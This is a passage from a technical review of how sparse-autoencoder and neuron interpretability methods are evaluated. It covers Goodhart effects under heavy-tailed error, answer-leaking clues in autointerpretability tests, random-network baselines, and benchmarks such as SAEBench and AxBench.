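The other assumption is that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are uncommon but far from negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze a case where the true goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, so the measure seems excellent. As selection becomes stricter, the true value of the selected options first rises close to 1, then drops sharply and ends at 0.5, the same as with no selection.

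This happens because the goal can never exceed 1, so an option with an extreme score must have an extreme error, and such an error reveals nothing about quality. An interpretability score with an upper limit can behave similarly if a few versions have errors much larger than the real differences between versions. Suppose one version in 1,000 has a bug that gives it the top score regardless of its quality, for instance by leaking the test answers to the scorer. All the other versions follow the earlier example with three variances of 1. The expected real gain depends on how many versions the builder tries:

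| Versions tried | Chance that at least one has the bug | Expected gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

A person who tunes a method by hand may never try enough versions to reach the decline. An automated search can easily try that many, and its score will keep improving throughout.

Heavy-tailed error that is unrelated to quality can cancel the benefit of selection but can't push the result below average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selection can do unlimited harm if the worst options also have the heaviest-tailed errors, even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. They illustrate a milder form of this harm with a simulated recommendation system whose designers' measure underestimates how strongly past recommendations change what users want. Across 100,000 possible settings, the measure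 had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. But the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best available true value was 56,539.

It is uncertain whether interpretability scores have errors like this. The nearest evidence is from two reward models, which are also language models that grade text. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) collected these models' rewards for thousands of random or model-written texts and found distributions that mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. But their guarantee of good results also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they expect that this is not the case.

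Random samples are also a weak test of what a search could find, so Kwa and colleagues used an optimizer to look for texts with very high rewards. The rewards it found were small. Deliberate attempts to inflate interpretability scores have been more successful. For example, Hsia and colleagues used a wrapper to make random words score higher than LIME had on the original model.

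## Whether the language model's score depends on the explanation

A high autointerpretability score is supposed to mean that the scorer could predict from the description where a latent fires. But the scorer also sees the test snippets, which may contain accidental clues to the right answers. A score based on such clues would be shared bias, because any fresh test built by the same code would contain them too. Chen searched four public pipelines for clues by writing explanation-free rules, which answer test items based on how the code built them, without using the description or the text.

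### How the marks give away the answer

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents and their descriptions, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. A typical test for the small model GPT-2 has 20 snippets where the latent fires and five where it doesn't. The activating snippets are usually 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token.

The code that builds these tests marks tokens differently in the two kinds of snippet. In an activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's maximum. No token activates in the other snippets, so the code marks a fixed number of tokens there at arbitrary positions. That number is the average count of tokens with any activation per activating snippet, rounded up. Tokens below the 30% threshold count toward this average but aren't marked in the activating snippets, so the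 non-activating snippets usually have more marks.

Suppose the invented latent 4,107, the one for transport delays, has three activating snippets:

| Snippet | Activations above zero | Cut-off for a mark | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 8, 4, 1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Flight | 10, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Bus | 6, 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

The snippets average 2.67 active tokens (3, 3 and 2), so every non-activating snippet gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can answer the whole test correctly by saying no to snippets with three marks and yes to the rest.

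Chen applied this count rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 latents. The non-activating snippets averaged 3.6 marks and the activating ones 1.9. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language model scorers. It misclassifies only the roughly 6% of activating snippets that have the same number of marks as the non-activating ones, so its balanced accuracy is about ½(0.94 + 1) = 0.97.

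No rule that uses only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½(1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ |p₊(m) − p₋(m)|

Here p₊(m) and p₋(m) are the shares of activating and non-activating snippets with mark pattern m, and the sum runs over all patterns. In the invented example no pattern occurs in both classes, so TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible. If the code drew the marks for both classes from the same distribution, TV would be 0 and no such rule could do better than guessing.

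The comparison with the scorers is somewhat unfair, because the count rule uses the number of marks in the non-activating snippets, which the code calculates from the activations that the scorer has to predict. Chen therefore tried three rules that don't need this number. The first answered yes when a snippet had fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the test, and it scored 0.905. The second answered yes when the marks formed one unbroken span, and it scored 0.924. The third answered yes when a snippet's mark count differed from the most common count. It scored only 0.173, presumably because the most common count usually belongs to the activating snippets.

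Trying several rules on the same data and keeping the good ones is itself a small selection loop. Chen therefore froze the two successful rules, preregistered the analysis and tested the rules on 500 new latents from the same SAE. The rules scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models, so almost none of their original advantage came from luck.

The result may not hold for other models. For Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia had only 27 suitable tests of 12 latents. The count rule again scored higher than the language models, 0.981 against 0.794. Without the number, the fewer-marks rule scored 0.837, but its lead was uncertain (−0.134 to 0.171), and the unbroken-span rule scored 0.730, below the language models.

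Neuronpedia also doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. Running a published version of the scoring code on all 2,030 stored tests produced the same marks as Chen's reconstruction and the same snippet order as Neuronpedia's records. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version it used, but a different marking procedure would be unlikely to reproduce the order every time.

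The current version of EleutherAI's pipeline contains a similar clue. When Chen rebuilt its test snippets, every non-activating snippet had a mark at position 24 of its 32 tokens, counting from zero. Only 4.3% of activating snippets had a mark there, so checking that one position gave a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench avoids this particular problem because its test shows the snippets without marks.

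### Clues in simulation tests

Simulation doesn't mark any tokens, but the way the code crops snippets can reveal where the latent fires. In Neuronpedia's GPT-2 snippets, 91.3% of the activating examples peak on the ninth token. Predicting that the latent fires only on the ninth token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

The data that Bills and colleagues released for GPT-2 XL has a different weakness. Because its tests mix strongly activating passages with random ones, a simulator gets credit for identifying the right passages even if it can't identify which words matter. Chen predicted each passage's true average activation for every token in it, which scored 0.288 over 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. A simulator couldn't cheat this way, since the method requires the true averages. A description that identifies the right kind of passage deserves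 some credit, but a single correlation doesn't separate this from accuracy on individual words.

The two parts can be separated:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, and r_b is the correlation between real and predicted passage averages. The squares of η and η̂ are the shares of the real and predicted variation that lie between passages. Chen used this formula to compare GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from listed answers instead of generating text. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that difference came from the second term, so Jev was mostly better at picking out passages and only slightly better at picking out words.

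### Whether the scorers used the clues

The number of marks in each snippet may not affect the judgments of a language model that reads twenty-five snippets. If the stored scorers used the count, they should have rejected activating snippets with the same number of marks as the non-activating ones. Chen found no sign of this. Llama 3.1 70B accepted these snippets about as often as others from the same test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted them 5 percentage points more often.

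However, Gemini may have used the position of the marks. Its acceptance rate for activating snippets was 24 points lower when the central token was unmarked. Such snippets may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same snippets fell by only about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

In the most direct test, Chen removed the clue by giving each non-activating snippet the marks of an activating one, leaving the text and description unchanged. The count rule's balanced accuracy fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama's changed by −0.001, with an uncertainty of −0.005 to 0.003, so its score had not depended on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the more suspect of the two scorers, could not be tested because Google had retired it by then. Its replacement, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the clue, though a quarter of its replies were unreadable.

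Chen also built new simulation tests from natural text, using 64-token windows in which the peak could fall anywhere. Scores on these tests depended on the descriptions. Jev's average correlation over 49 latents was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among latents. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively.

Jev had scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's own snippets, and their shorter length is a more likely cause than the position clue. When a further experiment varied length and cropping separately, shorter windows raised the score by 0.084, while centering the peak lowered it by 0.006.

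Chen also did not show that the clues had changed any published ranking. Jev ranked the 49 latents similarly on Neuronpedia's snippets and on natural text, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Its ranking on the Neuronpedia snippets also correlated with the strength of the position clue, at 0.512, but a preregistered test did not find that the clue had distorted the ranking. The test's result is fairly weak reassurance. When Chen added a position clue to other snippets, the ranking hardly changed, so nobody knows how large a distortion the test would have detected.

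The best evidence on comparisons between SAEs concerns two dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B. Paulo and colleagues found a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for the dictionary with 131,000 latents than for the one with 16,000. The count rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary, so a scorer that followed this clue would have understated the gap. When Llama did the scoring, removing the clues changed the gap by only 0.004. But Llama had not reproduced the published gap even before the clues were removed. Its scores were slightly higher for the smaller dictionary, and the difference could have been chance.

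Chance also limits how useful these tests are for choosing between explanations. GPT-4o mini's descriptions scored 0.098 higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.062 higher on natural windows, but the second difference wasn't statistically significant. When Chen used Jev to pick the best description of each latent, the choice differed between two halves of the same test about as often as it differed between the Neuronpedia and natural tests. Ten windows per latent were too few to identify the best description, with or without clues.

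The danger is greater if a builder trains a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia snippets to predict which tokens a latent fires on. It scored 0.526 on new latents, and an identical model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, so the descriptions added little. On natural windows, the model trained with descriptions scored only 0.193. It used the descriptions to some extent, since replacing them with blanks removed 88% of its score, but part of that drop may have occurred because blanks were unlike anything in its training.

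Chen proposes reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, tested on the same items. A score counts as evidence about a description only if the scorer beats that rule with the real description but not with a shuffled one. By this standard, fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 snippets are not evidence that the descriptions are good, even though Llama evidently used the descriptions to produce them. The standard is strict, but it protects readers who have only the published score and can't rerun the scorer.

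### Networks that have learned nothing

A score can depend on the description and still say little about what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, trained SAEs on networks with random weights and scored their latents in the usual way. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

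| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | Replaced all weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors that represent each token |
| Step 0 | Used the model's own weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise for every token |

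Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the descriptions. On the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In their examples from early layers, four control latents scored between 0.46 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and four latents from the same layers of the trained network scored between 0.84 and 0.99. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that the scores could also be used to distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

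The trained and random networks differed more in their latents than in their scores. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens. For example, a layer 24 latent in one random network responded to the word "tasks". A layer 16 latent in the trained network responded to various house numbers in European addresses and scored 0.957. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token and grows as its activation spreads over more. Entropy rose with depth in the trained network but generally stayed lower in the random ones. Only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

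One reply is that random networks preserve real structure from the text, as the random versions of BERT seem to have done in the probing experiments. Even with random embeddings, "tasks" enters the network as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn to detect it. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves with a simple model. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few items from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any random matrix W gives

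Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of the same few items from a new dictionary, WD, so it keeps the sparse structure. In the control, each word had a different vector each time it appeared, so there was no such structure, and the scores fell to chance.

This reply seems right about most of the scores. A description such as "the word tasks" is true of the latent in the random network, so it should do well in a test of where the latent fires. The random networks may also have created some sparsity themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as when the input had structure. They do not determine which effect matters more in full-size models.

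Either way, a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, and a builder who selects by that score might end up with simpler latents. In the random networks, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse descriptions, so a dictionary of single-token detectors would score well. Trained networks may still contain more than random ones do. Heap and colleagues point to an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs recovered meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones.

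### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random weights, so each latent added a random direction to the reconstruction. The second had an encoder fixed at random weights, and training changed only its firing thresholds and the decoder. In the third, the soft-frozen version, the decoder could learn, but each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

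On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAE's descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and judged 100 snippets for each of 200 latents. The comparison uses only one training run, so it may not show that random directions are as interpretable as learned ones.

That conclusion would go too far, for two reasons. A cosine of 0.8 leaves a good deal of room to learn. If d₀ is the random starting direction, the trained direction can be

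d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u is any direction at right angles to d₀. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, as here, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, so the trained direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept. Chance alone would essentially never produce such a close match.

The other reason is that the test depends on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen version had a fully trained encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, which is far from a match but still surprisingly high for latents whose firing patterns were set mostly at random.

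Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on measures that don't need descriptions. One is explained variance, the same measure as NLAs' FVE. Another is probing, which tests how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. Causal editing, a third, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, a successful edit would make the language model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

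| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained SAEs, and gives baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing. These scores come from different restricted SAEs, each the best of the three baselines on its measure. Choosing the best baseline for each measure is also a form of selection, and it makes the baselines look better than any one of them was. Across several models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons can't establish that the SAEs were equal.

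Their experiment with ground truth gives stronger evidence against using reconstruction to choose an SAE. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reconstructed the activations equally well, with an explained variance of 0.71. But the TopK design recovered 43% of the true directions, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to the language model, where restricted versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained version.

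### When one model writes and scores

Both studies of randomized networks and SAEs used the same language model as explainer and scorer. A model may favor its own work, which is called self-preference. Studies of language model judges published in 2026 controlled for the judge's quality and found less self-preference than earlier research had suggested. A weak judge may accept its own wrong answer to a hard problem because it can't detect the mistake, and it may accept the same mistake from another model just as readily. Self-preference is only the extent to which a judge accepts its own mistakes more readily than the same mistakes from another model.

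A scorer's bias toward its own style would affect results less in fuzzing or detection than in a comparison of two essays, because the activations determine the correct answers. If the scorer marks more snippets as matching when the same model wrote the description, its accuracy rises on activating snippets but falls on the others, and balanced accuracy weights both equally. The more serious risk is that the explainer and scorer, as copies of one model, interpret a vague phrase in the same unusual way. The scorer could then make correct predictions from a description nobody else could use.

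To measure whether scorers give higher scores to neuron descriptions from their own model family, researchers would need at least two explainers and two scorers from different families. Suppose scorer A gives explainer A's descriptions 0.80 and explainer B's 0.76, while scorer B gives them 0.74 and 0.76. Each scorer rates its own family's descriptions higher, by 0.04 and 0.02, so the combined effect is 0.06. With only scorer A, the 0.04 difference could mean that explainer A writes better descriptions.

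The available comparisons of explainers don't have this design. Van der Ben and colleagues tested two explainers but used only Gemini Flash as the scorer. Chen had Jev compare two OpenAI explainers. So the size of self-preference in neuron descriptions appears to be unknown. Self-preference probably doesn't explain the results for random networks, because the same Llama model wrote and scored the descriptions for every version, including the control that stayed near chance.

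Comparing the judge's preferences with people's can also catch mistakes that all language models might share. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, human and language model preferences matched exactly in 64% of cases. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong in the other 36%, because people also disagree with one another about which explanation is better. But agreement is low enough that if the judge prefers one method's explanations only slightly more often than another's, people may not prefer them. Agreement on preferences is also a weaker check than comparing explanations with the activations, since a person can prefer a clear description that is false.

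### The claim that individual neurons are interpretable

These doubts apply to the claims in late 2026 that researchers can understand most neurons without an SAE. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, Bills and colleagues found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. The 2023 and 2026 figures come from different models and methods, so the increase does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have become. Cammarata also calls the audits behind the newer figures preliminary, and those figures depend on how many weak activations an auditor considers.

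The companion study by Tigges and colleagues includes one important control, baselines that use random directions. In their analysis of what neurons compute, these baselines can show whether neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons in the same trained model. Heap and colleagues make a different comparison, testing whether the scores would have been just as high in a network that had learned nothing.

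Besides detection and simulation, Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions with input synthesis, which means writing new text from a description and running the model on it. This test could be the hardest to pass by accident, because the neuron itself determines the result and no scorer is needed. For the detection and simulation scores, a reader should look for the results with shuffled descriptions and for the best explanation-free rule on the same snippets. Without those figures, a high score would be open to Chen's objections.

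Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in one part of a model raised its prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that these figures came from a single model and repeated the measurement on 23 open models. With the same allowed rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. Despite the smaller share, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Someone explaining a large model's answer would therefore have many more neurons to read, though the measurement doesn't show whether each neuron is understandable.

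testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the Goodfire researchers had used, and suggested trying random words, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than simply reading the prompt does. That would be a useful control here, because a description can predict where a neuron fires by naming an obvious topic of the text.

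Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program rely less on when neurons fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the model's output and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This does not rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

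One of their examples shows a weakness of autointerpretability scores that even a perfect scorer would not fix. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The description of when this neuron fires, generated with Choi and colleagues' system, doesn't mention John. A fuzzing or simulation test could give that description a high score for predicting the activations, even though it omits what the neuron contributes to the answer.

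The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares neurons with other methods on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their contributions to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Beating keyword search is good evidence that the neurons do more than respond to particular words. An autointerpretability score could not establish this for the latents of random networks. The result is weaker evidence for the descriptions, because they only partly guided the selection.

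## Whether better SAE scores carry over to other measures

When a higher selection score brings no improvement on a second measure, the builder may have overfitted, meaning the gain came from luck or quirks of one test. In that case, the gain will shrink or vanish when the builder computes the same score on fresh data. But a repeatable gain can also fail to carry over because the two measures are only weakly related. For example, someone who practices spelling will do better on every spelling test but may not write better essays.

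Most published SAE failures seem to reflect a weak relationship between SAE scores and other measures. In some cases, though, the other measure was too unreliable to show whether the relationship was weak.

### Eight measures of the same SAE

Researchers have mostly compared SAE designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether the designs that do best on this comparison also do better on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000, and scored them on eight metrics.

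| Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model predicts text almost as well when the SAE's copy replaces its activations |
| Autointerpretability | GPT-4o mini can tell from a latent's description which snippets activate it |
| Sparse probing | The few latents most relevant to a concept, such as French text, identify it well |
| Feature absorption (reversed) | A concept's main latents fire whenever the concept is present |
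| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave others intact |
| Unlearning | Suppressing a few latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the latents for one category harms that category's classifier and no others |

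Loss recovered is the measure of reconstruction:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's prediction error on ordinary text, H* is its error when the SAE's copy replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0, the SAE recovers (12.0 − 2.3)/(12.0 − 2.0) = 97% of the loss.

To compute SCR, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. If its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 0.95, the score is (0.74 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40.

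Large gains in reconstruction did carry over. The standard ReLU design had the worst loss recovered, and every newer design also beat it on absorption, causal editing, SCR and TPP. (It did have the best results on sparse probing with a single latent, at an unusually high L0.)

Among the newer designs, reconstruction scores were poor predictors of performance on other metrics. The Matryoshka design trains nested dictionaries, so that the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activations alone before the rest add detail. At an L0 below 100, it ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction, so a builder selecting on that score would have rejected it. Yet in the usual range of L0, it did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, causal editing, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). On absorption and SCR, hierarchical designs like this one led by 30% to 40%.

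Selecting for sparsity can do harm because of absorption. When a latent for "pig" fires, a latent for "mammal" adds no information, and training favors fewer active latents. The SAE therefore tends to learn a "mammal" latent that stays off for pigs. Similarly, a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. This improves the SAE's L0, but anyone who uses that latent to detect the concept will miss cases without knowing which.

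Larger dictionaries also improved some scores and worsened others. Autointerpretability and loss recovered generally rose with more latents, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell in most. The larger dictionary that scored higher on fuzzing in Paulo and colleagues' work may therefore also have had more gaps in what its latents cover. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split general concepts into many narrow ones. They also trained every size on the same amount of text, which may not have been enough for the largest.

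Overfitting is unlikely to explain these results. The SAEs were trained on the Pile, and the researchers measured loss recovered on a different dataset, OpenWebText, so the reconstruction gains held up on new data. But when the SAE designs were fairly similar, those gains did little to predict the other metrics. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representations of professions and similar concepts.

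### Adding SAEs to ordinary probes

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE helps someone who already has ordinary methods. They collected 113 datasets for probes, including one of headlines labeled by whether they ran on the front page. Each SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression.

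To avoid evaluating methods on the same data used to select them, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and reported its result on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. An extra candidate can lower test performance because it sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance. SAE probes did not help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

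They also often did worse on test data that differed from the training data. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. Its description was "mentions of living rooms", which would probably do well in an autointerpretability test on English text.

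These comparisons measure how useful SAEs are, but an SAE could improve a great deal and still lose to logistic regression. The more direct test of transfer compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) concludes that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The link between reconstruction and probing again looks weak, because the improvement in reconstruction was well established by then. Probing is also a proxy, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might offer only a small advantage over a probe trained directly on labels.

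The results for SAE probes depended as much on the strength of the competing method as on the SAE. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They summarized each text by taking the highest value of every latent across all tokens, and did the same with the raw activations, although this method works badly for them. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% with only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the competitors included a probe that learned which tokens to weigh. In their post, they describe this as a repeated pattern in which "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs".

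Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025). SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute, at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this and parallel work. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation.

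### Detecting a concept and steering with it

The clearest case of a weak link comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering with them. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automated descriptions of SAE latents for two Gemma models. For detection, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and every method had to separate these from other texts. For steering, every method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F):

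steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Steering strength has a large effect on the score, so Wu and colleagues chose the strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
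|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

In the last row, Wu and colleagues replaced the latent that had the right description with the one that best separated labeled training texts. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 on texts they had not used to choose the latent, so overfitting does not explain the gain. Steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was even better at detection and worse at steering. Evidently, a direction can indicate whether a concept is present without making the model talk about it.

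A classifier that only counted words reached a detection score of 0.914, presumably because the texts that GPT-4o mini wrote contained telltale words. A method could therefore score well on this test without capturing anything deeper about the model.

The low scores for SAEs also partly reflect their descriptions. Wu and colleagues say that automated descriptions often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labeled latents with a supervised procedure. SAEs then came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark. This is a large improvement, though still well below prompting. Even when the procedure used only its interpretability-based components, it picked latents that were surprisingly good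 at causing what their labels described. The dictionaries therefore contained better latents for steering than the first comparison had used.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

AxBench compared methods and individual latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, testing whether those with higher autointerpretability scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's test on 1,000 latents per SAE, then steered with 100 of these latents and computed AxBench's steering score.

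They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the SAEs two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, where chance would give 50%. Selecting an SAE by autointerpretability should therefore improve steering somewhat, but not reliably.

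The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (L0 of about 50), at 0.54. At an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22, but each level had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.165, with an interval that included zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity affecting both scores. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering.

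The link is weak partly because autointerpretability depends on the encoder, while steering uses the latent's decoder direction. Chanin showed this by shuffling an SAE's decoder, so that every latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction. The autointerpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the score for causal editing, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity, and it still scored 0.694 on autointerpretability. SAEBench reports plain accuracy instead of balanced accuracy, and ten of the 14 test snippets for each latent are random, so a scorer that always answered no would get about 71%. The useful range of scores is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1, and 0.79 is not far above the score of an SAE that has learned nothing.

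Wang and colleagues then tried to find the latents that steer best. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words:

C_k = −(1/k) × Σ log p_j, summed over the k most likely words

The latents that changed C_k the most, in either direction, became the candidates for steering. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. An earlier selection method reached 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on the same models. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over that method, but these averages imply about 30%. The larger figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs.

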